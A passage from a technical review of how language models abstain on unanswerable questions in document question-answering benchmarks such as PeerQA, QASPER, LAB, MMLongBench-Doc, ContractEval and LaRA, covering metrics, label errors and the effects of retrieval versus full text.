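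With one added assumption, a pair of rates is enough to estimate the whole curve. Suppose the model gives every question a "no answer" score and declines above some cutoff, and suppose the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow two bell curves of equal width. With *r* as recall on unanswerable questions and *f* as the false abstention rate, the distance between the two bell curves is

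d = z(r) − z(f)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Moving the cutoff changes *r* and *f* but not *d*, so *d* measures only how well the model separates the two classes.

For GPT-3.5, *d* is 0.33 with the top 50 and 0.28 with the full text. If the model had stayed on its top-50 curve while its false abstention rate rose to 0.75, it would have abstained on 84% of the unanswerable questions, close to the actual 83%. On this estimate, nearly all of the shift came from the model abstaining more readily.

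GPT-4o's recall on unanswerable questions, by contrast, stayed at 0.67, while its false abstention rate fell from 0.48 with the top 10 paragraphs to 0.40 with the top 50, then rose almost all the way back, to 0.47, with the full text. The drop at the top 50 was an improvement because GPT-4o still caught the same share of unanswerable questions. It probably happened because the search component found more of the evidence as it passed on more paragraphs.

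GPT-4o declined exactly 75 of the 112 unanswerable questions in each of the five settings, although the number of answerable questions it declined varied. The matching totals don't show whether it declined the same 75 each time. If it did, the other 37 probably had something in common, such as a misleading passage that the search always ranked near the top.

The other three models showed no common pattern when moving from the top 50 to the full text. Command-R declined more of both answerable and unanswerable questions, while Mistral declined fewer of both. Llama 3 correctly declined nine more unanswerable questions with almost the same number of false abstentions. If that difference is real, it was better at telling the two kinds apart with the full text. These PeerQA results therefore support no general rule about whether more text makes models decline more often. Results on LaRA, a later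 benchmark, showed the opposite trend to GPT-3.5's.

In a separate experiment, Baumgärtner and colleagues removed the option to decline and measured how well each answer agreed with the highlighted evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full text instead of the top 10, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.44 to 0.33 and Mistral's from 0.36 to 0.26, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.39. These scores help explain why GPT-3.5 declined far more often with the full text, and Mistral less often, when they had the option. Both models evidently had trouble using a whole paper, but they differed in how often they declined to answer.

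In another test, the two OpenAI models had to cite the paragraphs in the full text that supported their answers. GPT-4o cited 53% of the highlighted paragraphs on average, and GPT-3.5 cited 28%. GPT-3.5 probably declined many answerable questions because it had not found the answer.

### When macro-F1 and J disagree

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose macro-F1 to counter the class imbalance, and concluded that Command-R and GPT-4o offered the best trade-off. The two models' best macro-F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.57, but GPT-4o separated the two classes better, with a best J value of 0.26 compared with 0.15 for Command-R.

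With the full text, Command-R leads on macro-F1 by 0.57 to 0.53, but GPT-4o leads on J by 0.20 to 0.15. Command-R's macro-F1 benefits because it declines less often and most questions in the test have answers. If half the questions were unanswerable and both models kept the same recalls, GPT-4o would lead on macro-F1 too, by 0.60 to 0.56.

The clearest example is in the results that Baumgärtner and colleagues added in February 2025 for four open models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. With the full text, one of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had the same J as GPT-4o, 0.20. It attempted 86% of the answerable questions and declined 34% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-4o attempted 53% and declined 67%. Qwen's macro-F1 was higher (0.60 against 0.53), as was its accuracy (0.74 against 0.56), so those two scores alone would suggest that it was much better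 at recognising missing answers.

All four of these models usually answered. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, declined to answer 29% of the unanswerable questions when it had the top 10 paragraphs and none when it had the top 100, while its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77. The 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama, attempted 94% of the answerable questions from the full text, while Llama 3 8B with the stretched window attempted 38%. The two are the same size and closely related, so training probably accounts for much of the difference.

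### Problems with the labels

PeerQA labels questions as answerable or unanswerable based on the full paper, but in the retrieval settings the model sees only part of it. When the model receives the top 10 passages, about a third of the highlighted paragraphs are missing on average, and declining to answer because of missing paragraphs counts as a false abstention. The false abstention rates therefore overstate how often models misjudge whether the text they see answers the question, especially with few passages. Retrieval cannot cause the opposite error, because a question that the full paper leaves unanswerable is also unanswerable from a selection of its paragraphs.

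In the gold setting, models received exactly the paragraphs that the authors had highlighted, so missing evidence doesn't explain why they left answerable questions unanswered. GPT-4o answered only 45% of these questions, GPT-3.5 answered 49%, and Llama 3 answered between 40% and 45%, depending on the context window. Command-R answered 72% and Mistral 89%, but both answered most questions in every setting.

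Some of the highlighted evidence is too weak to support an answer. In one published example, the question is how the researchers selected their videos and activity classes. The highlighted sentence states only that complex human activities are usually hierarchical and made up of smaller parts. The authors explain that they selected videos of such activities, but the sentence only hints at this. A model that declined to answer from this evidence would be following its instructions reasonably.

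Baumgärtner and colleagues inspected the 80 lowest-scoring answers that GPT-3.5 generated from gold evidence. In 9 cases, the evidence made sense only with other parts of the paper, for example because an abbreviation was unexplained. In another 10, the evidence did not support the paper authors' own answer. These problems are probably less common across all questions, since only the worst answers were inspected, but they are unlikely to be negligible.

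GPT-4o also answered more questions from the top 50 retrieved paragraphs (228) than from gold evidence (171). The extra paragraphs may have supplied context or evidence that the authors had not marked. They may instead have given the model more material for unsupported answers, but this seems less likely because GPT-4o did not attempt more unanswerable questions as the number of paragraphs grew. In either case, its 45% is not an upper limit on the share of questions that can be answered from the papers, and the false abstention rates in the table overstate the models' mistakes by an unknown amount.

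### Prompts, windows and sample size

The prompts also had different rules for declining. With the full-text prompt, the model was to decline if the paper did not answer the question. With the retrieval prompt, it was to decline if the paragraphs "do not provide any information" to answer it. When a text holds only part of an answer, the retrieval rule therefore favours answering, while the full-text rule favours declining. Moon's experiment with one added line showed that small differences in wording can matter a great deal.

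Comparing the top 100 with the full text gives some idea of the size of this effect. The full text is only about a quarter longer on average, and for shorter papers the two settings contain much the same paragraphs. Yet GPT-3.5 declined 59% of all questions with the top 100 and 77% with the full text. The settings differ in wording and also in paragraph order, because the search component puts the most promising paragraphs first. Wording, order or both may therefore explain much of an increase that looks like an effect of length. Their effect must vary between models, because Llama 3 declined fewer questions with the full text (65%) than with the top 100 (75%).

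Baumgärtner and colleagues cut off text that did not fit in a model's context window. GPT-3.5's window of 16,000 tokens holds an average paper but not the longest ones. If the answer was in the text they cut, the model was right to abstain based on what it received, but the test still counted this as a false abstention. GPT-4o and Command-R have windows of 128,000 tokens, so this problem hardly affects them.

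The 8,000-token version of Llama 3 cannot hold even an average paper, and its published full-text result is unusable because all nine figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 with the top 50, almost certainly a copying error. With the same top-10 text, this original version declined 63% of the questions and the version with the stretched window declined 55%, while J was nearly the same, at 0.14 and 0.15. Stretching the window had changed how readily the model declined, even with a text that fitted both windows easily.

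PeerQA has only 112 unanswerable questions, so these estimates are imprecise. GPT-4o's recall of 0.67 has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and its J of 0.20 has a margin of about 0.10. GPT-3.5's J of 0.08 with the full text is barely distinguishable from zero, and Mistral's three J values are not distinguishable from zero. Comparisons between settings are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because each model was given the same questions in every setting, but calculating how much more precise requires the result for each question. The questions also come in small groups about the same paper, judged by the same authors, so the true margins are a little wider.

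GPT-3.5's large shift in readiness is therefore well established, though its cause is not. The rise and fall of GPT-4o's J is much less certain.

### The 2026 rerun

*ScholarStack* (2026), by a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, reran the test with Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max. The paper mainly describes a system that turns research papers into structured notes for AI agents to reuse. Each note records one statement from a paper, the conditions under which it holds and the sentences that support it. The team used the same 495 questions to compare answers based on these notes with answers based on retrieved passages and on the full text.

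The PeerQA paper reports F1 scores and accuracy but not recalls. Those scores determine the number of correct decisions in each class, from which the recalls and J in the table below are calculated.

| Context | Input tokens | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | Recall, answerable | Recall, unanswerable | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 12,577 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Top 20 passages | 3,481 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
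| Top 10 passages | 1,864 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Structured notes | 1,350 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

With the full text, Qwen3.8-Max had a J of 0.38, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4o, a difference somewhat larger than sampling error would explain. On the bell-curve assumption, the distance between the two classes doubled, from 0.51 to 1.01. The improvement came entirely from answerable questions. Qwen3.8-Max, the newer model, attempted 286 of the 383, compared with 203 for GPT-4o, so it made about half as many false abstentions. It declined 71 of the 112 unanswerable questions, compared with 75 for GPT-4o, and gave unsupported answers to the rest, which were more than a third.

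Qwen3.8-Max had its highest J, macro-F1 and accuracy when it received the whole paper, whereas GPT-4o did best with the top 50 paragraphs. Qwen3.8-Max attempted about 58% of the answerable questions when given only the evidence the authors had highlighted, compared with 75% when given the full text. This adds to the suspicion that the highlights often leave out information needed to answer the question.

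Every condition in the rerun used the same answering prompt, which avoids one weakness of the original. The retrieval results are harder to compare across the two studies because *ScholarStack* used a different search method, and its top 10 passages contain about twice as much text as those in the 2025 paper. The team switched off Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning mode in several other experiments. If they did so here, these figures may understate what the model can do.

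*ScholarStack* presents the notes as an efficient substitute for the paper, reaching about 93% of the full-text macro-F1 (0.61 against 0.66) with about 11% of the tokens. The saving is real, but the 93% overstates how well the notes perform, since a system that never declined would reach 66% of the full-text score without reading anything. The notes keep about 80% of the full text's gain over that baseline. The model also declined 42 more questions with the notes than with the full text, and only 6 of those extra abstentions were on unanswerable questions. It did slightly better with the top 20 passages than with the notes, but used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

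Even with the full text, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy was 0.72, below the 0.77 it would have scored by never declining to answer. Its precision on unanswerable questions was 0.42, higher than GPT-4o's 0.29, but more than half of its abstentions were still on questions that the authors considered answerable. Some of those labels have little evidence behind them, so the model was probably right to abstain in some of these cases.

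The results by field point to another possible problem with the labels. In biomedicine and social science, 10 of the 22 questions are unanswerable, and Qwen3.8-Max declined none of the 10 when given the full text. In the other fields it declined 71 of 102 unanswerable questions. That gap is too large to be chance. The model may handle these subjects worse, or a handful of authors may have been stricter about what counts as an answer. Reading the ten questions alongside the papers would probably show which explanation is right.

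## Other human-labelled tests: papers, illustrated reports and contracts

PeerQA has expert labels but only 112 unanswerable questions. Other human-labelled tests cover research papers, illustrated reports and contracts. The share of unanswerable questions in these tests ranges from 10% to 70%, and some question writers knew the documents far better than others.

### Questions from readers of an abstract

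Dasigi and colleagues showed QASPER's question writers only each paper's title and abstract, and asked for questions that they expected the full paper to answer. A separate group of annotators then read each paper in full and judged only 10.2% of the questions unanswerable. The instruction to the question writers probably helps explain this low share.

The original results from 2021 show why a score on unanswerable questions means little by itself. The model that Dasigi and colleagues trained scored 66.7 out of 100 on these questions when it received only the question, and 26.2 when it also received the full text. Human annotators scored 69.4. The model did well without the text because it could do little except answer "unanswerable". On questions whose answer was a stretch of text from the paper, it scored 5.9 without the text and 31.0 with it. Access to the paper made the model better at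 answering, but also much more likely to give unsupported answers.

Training the reader to pick out the evidence paragraphs as well as the answer raised its score on unanswerable questions from 26.2 to 45.0, but hardly changed its overall score. This version still wrongly declined to answer 34.5% of 55 answerable questions on which it did badly.

### LAB: asking for evidence, or retrieving first

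*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) combines six datasets in a benchmark called LAB, but measures abstention only on QASPER and Natural Questions. In Evidence Inference, one of the other four, the model reads a clinical trial report and decides whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. In Wice, it decides whether a web page supports a claim from Wikipedia, and in GovReport it summarises a US government report. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a confidentiality agreement implies, contradicts or does not mention a statement. "Not mentioned" resembles abstention, but the prompt lists it as one of three choices.

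Annotators often disagreed about whether a question had an answer. LAB labels a question with up to three annotations unanswerable only if every annotator did. With more than three, it allows one dissenter. So if two of three annotators considered a question unanswerable, LAB still labels it answerable and marks a model wrong for declining to answer.

LAB's prompts included an instruction to write "unanswerable" when the text held no answer. Because models often phrase this differently, a program also searched each reply for key phrases such as "not mentioned" or "not explicitly provided" and counted any match as an abstention. This method takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it can count correct answers as abstentions. For example, "No, the code is not provided" may be the correct answer to a question about whether a paper's code is available.

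The table gives LAB's "unanswerable F1" for the same models run in three ways. In the first, the model read the full document and gave only an answer. In the second, it also had to cite supporting paragraphs. In the third, it answered from two retrieved paragraphs.

| Model | QASPER, answer only | QASPER, with citations | QASPER, two paragraphs | Natural Questions, answer only | Natural Questions, with citations | Natural Questions, two paragraphs |
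|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65 | 70 | 51 | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68 | 71 | 56 | 56 | 57 | 61 |
| Flan-T5-XL (trained on each task) | 58 | 56 | 55 | 74 | 71 | 74 |
| LongChat 7B | 62 | 60 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 61 | 50 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

These scores appear to be macro-F1, so a QASPER score near 50 is poor. In a preliminary trial on 100 QASPER questions, six of seven open models scored between 47 and 49. A model that never declines would get about the same macro-F1 if up to a tenth of the questions were unanswerable, but its F1 on the unanswerable class alone would be 0.

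Asking for evidence had no consistent effect. It raised GPT-3.5's score by 5 points on QASPER and lowered it by 5 on Natural Questions, and the other models' scores changed by 3 points or less. GPT-4's figures are especially uncertain because Buchmann and colleagues gave it only 100 questions from each dataset, and probably no more than about ten of the QASPER questions were unanswerable.

Retrieving two paragraphs lowered every model's score on QASPER by 3 to 14 points, but on Natural Questions four of the five scores stayed the same or rose. This is probably because QASPER answers need 1.7 paragraphs of evidence on average, while one paragraph is always enough in LAB's version of Natural Questions. Two paragraphs are therefore more likely to miss part of the evidence on QASPER, so some reasonable abstentions count as errors, as in PeerQA. With ten paragraphs, GPT-4, Flan-T5 and Mistral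 scored within a point of their full-text results on both datasets.

Buchmann and colleagues also tried using the evidence a model cited to decide when to withhold its answer. On Natural Questions, answers that the cited paragraphs supported were more often right, but on QASPER, support barely predicted whether an answer was right. GPT-3.5's 50 worst-supported QASPER answers were often correct, but the model had cited too little evidence for 46 of them. A system that withheld poorly supported answers would have discarded many correct ones.

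### Illustrated reports

Ma, Zang and colleagues built *MMLongBench-Doc* (2024) from 135 PDFs, including financial reports, brochures, manuals and academic papers. The average document has 47.5 pages and about 21,000 tokens of text. Many answers are in tables, charts or photographs. Ten of the researchers wrote or edited the 1,082 questions after going through each document, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. They made 223 of the questions (20.6%) unanswerable from the document.

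Unlike LAB's prompts, the prompt here doesn't mention the option to decline. It tells the model to read the document and answer concisely, so the model has to say without being prompted that the answer is missing. GPT-4o then reduces each reply to a short answer or to "Not answerable". Replies saying that the model cannot read the images are labelled "Fail to answer" and earn no credit for abstention, a sensible distinction that most tests lack.

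The models received either images of the pages or text that a character-recognition program had extracted from them. The extracted text omits charts and pictures. The scores are percentages.

| Model and input | Answer on one page | Answer on several pages | Unanswerable | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, images | 54.5 | 41.5 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, images | 21.1 | 11.1 | 69.2 | 28.2 | 20.6 |
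| Claude 3 Opus, images | 25.6 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o, text | 35.4 | 29.3 | 18.6 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 21.2 | 16.4 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, text | 32.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 26.9 | 24.5 |

Accuracy gives full credit for a correct abstention, so a program that always printed "Not answerable" would score 20.6%. Eleven of the 14 models that received page images scored lower.

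F1 treats answerable questions as the positive class. Precision is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly. A correct abstention earns no credit and only avoids lowering precision, so a model that always declines scores 0. Accuracy and F1 can rank models differently: with extracted text, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o on accuracy (31.2 to 30.1) but lower on F1 (24.8 to 30.5).

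With page images, GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly than Gemini, but it declined only about 20% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 69% for Gemini. On the definition above, the published scores imply that GPT-4o also declined about 3% of the answerable questions and Gemini roughly 40%. Youden's J is higher for Gemini (about 0.29 against 0.17), but the bell-curve distance *d*, used above for PeerQA, is higher for GPT-4o. These results therefore do not show which model was better at recognising a missing answer.

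Overall scores have since risen a good deal. The *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* lists 19 models, and the best, released in November 2025, has an accuracy of 61.9%. In *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, Veselka (2026) raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.8 to 57.3 on a corrected version of the test. *SynthDocBench* (2026) says the best results on MMLongBench-Doc are still far below those on single-page documents. The test's annotators scored 65.8% on a sample of 238 questions.

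None of these newer results includes a separate figure for unanswerable questions, so it is unclear whether abstention has improved. If GPT-4o had declined every unanswerable question in 2024 and given the same answers to the rest, its accuracy would have been about 59%. A score of 61.9% could therefore come mostly from better abstention, mostly from better reading, or from a mix of the two.

### Contracts, where most answers are missing

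Lawyers reviewing a contract look for particular clauses, such as a cap on liability or a ban on competing, and most contracts contain only some of them. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 commercial contracts in which law students labelled 41 types of clause. In the test portion, 70% of the pairs of contract and clause type have no matching clause, so a model that always declined to answer would be right 70% of the time. Tests of this kind usually have more answerable questions than unanswerable ones.

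Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much irrelevant text a lawyer would have to read to find most of the clauses. Their models gave each candidate passage a confidence score and highlighted those above a minimum, which the researchers lowered until the model had found 80% of the labelled clauses. Precision at 80% recall is the share of highlighted passages that match a labelled clause at that minimum. A passage matches if at least half of the distinct words in the passage and the clause combined appear in both.

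The best model of 2021, DeBERTa-xlarge, reached 44.0% precision, while a 2018 model, BERT-base, reached 8.2%. To find 80 of 100 clauses, a lawyer would have to read about 180 highlighted passages with DeBERTa and about 980 with BERT. When the models had to find 90% of the clauses, DeBERTa's precision fell to 17.8% and every other model's fell to zero.

Fixing recall is a good way to compare models because a model can't improve its result by declining more or less readily. Precision would still fall, however, if the test included more contracts without the clause. The measure also requires a confidence score for every passage, which prompted models don't normally give.

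Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore used other measures in *ContractEval*, which tested 19 models and model variants on CUAD's test contracts. Each model received a whole contract and a question, and had to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". Liu and colleagues report the false abstention rate, which is how often each model gave that reply when the contract did contain the clause, and call this "laziness".

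They do not report how often the models produced a clause for a contract that had none, but their scores are enough to calculate it. They publish both F1 and F2, which gives more weight to recall, and the two scores together determine precision and recall. Precision, recall and the 30/70 split then give the number of unsupported answers.

| Model | False abstentions | Unsupported answers (calculated) | Complete clause found (calculated) | F1 | *d* |
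|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% | 69% | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% | 62% | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 49% | 71% | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% | 41% | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 11.0% | 14% | 49% | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 20% | 36% | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 85% | 31% | 0.19 | – |

Gemma hardly ever declined. It produced a clause for about 85% of the pairings that had none, although Liu and colleagues call its zero "impressive".

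The first five rows have almost the same *d*, although their false abstention rates range from 1% to 25%. If the bell-curve assumption holds, GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and the small Qwen model were about equally good at telling whether a clause was present, and differed mainly in how readily they declined. "Laziness" is a misleading name for that difference. Qwen's weakness was copying out the whole clause, which it did for only 41% to 49% of the clauses.

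Lawyers may reasonably prefer Gemini's behaviour to Qwen's, since missing a clause can do far more harm than having to read an extra passage. But an average over 41 clause types can hide serious weaknesses on particular types. GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same as GPT-4.1 overall. Its F1 was about 0.9 on clauses naming the governing law, but close to zero on those covering uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal.

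### Which scores can be compared

The tests differ in almost everything that affects an abstention score.

| Test | Unanswerable | Average length | Who wrote the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 10% | 3,900 words | Researchers who had seen the title and abstract |
| Natural Questions | about half | 4,700 words | People searching Google |
| PeerQA | 23% | 11,700 tokens | Reviewers of the paper |
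| MMLongBench-Doc | 21% | 47.5 pages | Researchers who had gone through the document |
| CUAD test contracts | 70% | about 18 pages | Legal professionals, with one list for all contracts |

F1 scores are not comparable across these tests because each test uses F1 to measure something different. In LAB it measures only the decision to decline, in MMLongBench-Doc it gives credit for correct answers, and in ContractEval it gives credit for complete clauses. Even two QASPER results may not be comparable, because Dasigi and colleagues accept an answer that matches any one annotator, while LAB first merges the annotators' verdicts into one label.

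Precision on unanswerable questions, meaning the share of a model's abstentions that are correct, depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. About 96% of GPT-4.1's "no related clause" replies were correct, whereas the best precision in the main PeerQA results was 41%. With PeerQA's proportion of unanswerable questions and the same error rates, GPT-4.1's precision would fall to about 77%.

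Recall and the false abstention rate are safer to compare, but the questions and prompts still differ. The *d* of 2.3 on contracts is more than twice the 1.0 that Qwen3.8-Max, a newer model, reached on PeerQA. Contracts are probably easier because a contract without a source-code escrow clause usually doesn't discuss escrow at all, whereas a reviewer's question nearly always concerns something the paper does discuss. Recall on MMLongBench-Doc may be low partly because the prompt doesn't include the option to decline.

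Scores on tests that draw on the same documents are not necessarily comparable either. *LegalBench* (2023) turns 38 of CUAD's clause types into yes-or-no tasks in which exactly half the answers are "yes". The model sees one clause at a time, so it can do well without searching a contract.

The most reliable comparisons are between models given the same test, prompt and scoring, or between settings of one model.

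### When the annotator missed the answer

Annotators who tire or skim while checking a long document sometimes mark an answerable question as unanswerable. If a model then finds the passage they missed and answers correctly, its answer counts as unsupported.

Even a small rate of such oversights matters when few questions are unanswerable. Suppose a test has 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, and annotators overlook the answer to 3% of the 900. They would then label 127 questions unanswerable, 27 of them (21%) wrongly, and a perfect model would score only 79% recall on that class. If 700 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, as in CUAD, annotators with the same 3% error rate would mislabel only 9 of 709.

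QASPER's annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable, but two people who each marked a random 10.2% of questions as unanswerable would agree 82% of the time. If the 90% refers to pairs of annotators, then when one marked a question unanswerable, the other agreed only about half the time. In that case, disputed questions would outnumber those both marked unanswerable by about two to one. LAB's rule classes every disputed question with only two or three annotations as answerable. This guards against one annotator overlooking an answer, but it also lets one annotator's mistaken answer override another's correct judgment that the question is unanswerable.

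Dasigi and colleagues also checked 100 questions that had several annotations and judged 75.8% of the individual answers correct. The other 24.2% includes every kind of mistake, not only overlooked answers. At least one annotator was right on 98% of the questions, which is a good reason to collect several annotations.

Ma and colleagues looked for errors in MMLongBench-Doc by having GPT-4o answer the questions and sending its disagreements back to the annotators. They found and corrected problems in 13.8% of the annotations, but many others remained. In 2026 Veselka used language models to flag 342 of the 1,091 questions in the released set, reviewed them by hand, changed 251 and removed 16. Many of the changes only fixed typos or vague wording, so these counts don't give a rate of answerability errors either. But at least one corrected the error described above. A question asked what percentage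 of survey respondents used the internet more than twice a month, and the annotators had marked it unanswerable although the document gave the figure.

Some labels are debatable even when nobody has overlooked anything. If a report lists no accidents, "none" and "the report does not say" may both be fair answers to a question about how many there were. Veselka's corrected version accepts "0" or "None" for some questions labelled unanswerable. QASPER's annotators faced the same difficulty with yes-or-no questions, and in 3% of the answerable cases they answered "no" only because the paper never mentioned the thing asked about. CUAD largely avoids the problem because the absence of a clause is the correct finding. It also had more checking than the other tests. Three further annotators verified each label against more than 100 pages of rules, though Hendrycks and colleagues give no error rate.

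Using a model to find bad labels cannot expose an answer that both the model and the annotator missed, and it may favour the model that does the checking. The second effect was small in MMLongBench-Doc. Rechecking raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 0.4, while the gap between them was already more than 20 points.

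## Retrieval against full text on the same questions

Asking a model the same questions twice, once with a few retrieved passages and once with the whole document, can show how the amount of text affects abstention. PeerQA allows this comparison but has only 112 unanswerable questions. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made it with 608 and tested eleven models. Nearly every model declined more of the unanswerable questions when it saw only the passages. It is much less clear that retrieval made the models better at recognising a missing answer, because they also gave many fewer right answers to other questions.

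### LaRA's unanswerable questions

LaRA has 2,326 questions about novels, academic papers and the financial reports of US companies. Li and colleagues built one set for models with a 32,000-token window, with texts averaging about 27,000 tokens, and another for models with a 128,000-token window, with texts averaging about 94,000. The first set uses novelettes and quarterly reports, and the second uses full novels and annual reports. The team joined several papers that cite one another to make the academic texts long enough, and changed the names of characters in the novels so that a model could not simply remember the plot.

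Three of the four question types are answerable. Location questions need one sentence or paragraph, reasoning questions need an inference or a calculation, and comparison questions need two separate parts of the text. The fourth type, which Li and colleagues call "hallucination detection", is unanswerable and has 230 questions in the 32k set and 378 in the 128k set.

GPT-4o wrote the questions from a few human-written examples, and people checked a sample. For the unanswerable ones, the prompt required questions that used the document's own terms but had no answer stated or implied in the text. One example is a question about the type of flower a character placed on a grave, when the novel never mentions him placing any.

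In the retrieval condition, the model received five passages of 600 tokens each, chosen by a search that matched both meaning and keywords. The passages made up roughly 11% of a text in the shorter set and 3% in the longer set. GPT-4o then judged each reply right or wrong against a reference answer. For each of two models, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 100 replies to unanswerable questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.96 and 0.98, so the judging is probably not a serious problem.

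The table gives each model's recall on unanswerable questions, which is the percentage of them it handled correctly. The last column shows how many percentage points retrieval's lead over full text grew between the two sets.

| Model | 32k, full text | 32k, retrieval | 128k, full text | 128k, retrieval | Growth in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1 | 91.0 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 2.2 |
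| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6 | 88.0 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 78.4 | 56.3 | 67.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.8 | 67.2 | 32.1 | 59.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.1 | 83.8 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 86.6 | 44.0 | 77.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | 74.1 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 76.9 | 28.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 35.3 | 71.7 | 14.8 | 57.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 83.7 | 58.4 | 78.4 | 15.0 |
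| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.4 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 71.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.1 | 79.7 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 2.8 |
| Average | 71.3 | 81.7 | 49.7 | 72.1 | 12.0 |

Retrieval was ahead in 21 of the 22 comparisons, by an average of 10.4 points in the 32k set and 22.4 in the 128k set. The exception was Qwen 2.5 72B in the 32k set. GPT-4o had the highest overall score with full text in the 32k set, but five of the seven open models declined more of that set's unanswerable questions than it did.

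### Is it the length?

Li and colleagues suggest that a full document contains more irrelevant text, which distracts the model into making up an answer. The gap grows from 10.4 to 22.4 points, which seems to support this explanation. But the two sets contain different documents and questions, so length is not the only thing that changed.

Models with retrieval read about 3,000 tokens in both sets, yet their accuracy on unanswerable questions fell by 9.6 points on average from the shorter set to the longer one. The amount of text they read cannot explain that fall. If it happened because the questions in the longer set are harder, that difficulty presumably lowered the full-text scores too, and we should subtract it from the full-text drop to get a rough estimate of the effect of length.

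GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 16 points with the full text and by 11 with retrieval, which leaves about 5 points that length might explain. This difference, shown in the last column of the table, is 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The remainders for GPT-4o and Claude are too small to mean much. Each comes from four measured percentages, and with 230 and 378 questions the 95% margin is up to about 10 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude. The two versions of Llama 3.3 70B differ only in the numerical precision of their weights, yet their remainders are 8 points apart. Llama's 21 points are well outside the margin. Mistral Nemo's small remainder is misleading because the model declined only 35% of the unanswerable questions in the shorter set, which left little room for a drop.

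*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reran LaRA with some newer models, and the same subtraction gives a similar result. For four closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), accuracy on unanswerable questions fell by 14.6 points with full text and 12.7 points with five retrieved passages, a difference of about 2 points. For five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, it fell by 20.1 and 8.4 points, a difference of about 12.

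However, the subtraction may remove too much. A search through a novel has more text to choose from than a search through a novelette, so its top five passages will probably resemble the question more closely. The model then reads more passages that seem to answer the question but don't. This is an effect of the document's length, even though the model never sees the whole document.

Shim and colleagues' results offer some support for this. The closed models' accuracy on unanswerable questions was 6 points lower in the longer set than in the shorter set when they received a single passage, and 21 points lower when they received 25. Harder questions alone would not obviously explain this difference. But 25 passages make up nearly half of a text in the shorter set and only 13% of one in the longer set, so the passages in the longer set are more closely related to the question.

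Some of the "unanswerable" labels may also be wrong. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o separate segments of the text to write the answerable questions, but they don't explain how much they gave it for the unanswerable ones. If it had only a segment, or overlooked something, the answer may be elsewhere in the document. That is more likely in a longer document, and it would most hurt a model with the full text, which could find the answer and lose credit for giving it.

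LaRA gives fairly good evidence that long texts made several open models from 2024 less likely to decline to answer, but very little evidence of this for the strongest closed models. A cleaner test would keep the question fixed and add text around it.

### More passages, fewer abstentions

Shim and colleagues also gave each model different amounts of the same document, so the comparison uses the same questions. These are their results on the 128k set, as percentages of correct replies.

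| Text supplied | Unanswerable, open models | Unanswerable, closed models | Location, open models | Location, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passage | 84.9 | 83.7 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| 5 passages | 74.1 | 71.6 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| 10 passages | 70.3 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
| 25 passages | 65.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 80.0 |
| 50 passages | 61.2 | 52.7 | 67.9 | 80.3 |
| Full text | 49.5 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 88.0 |

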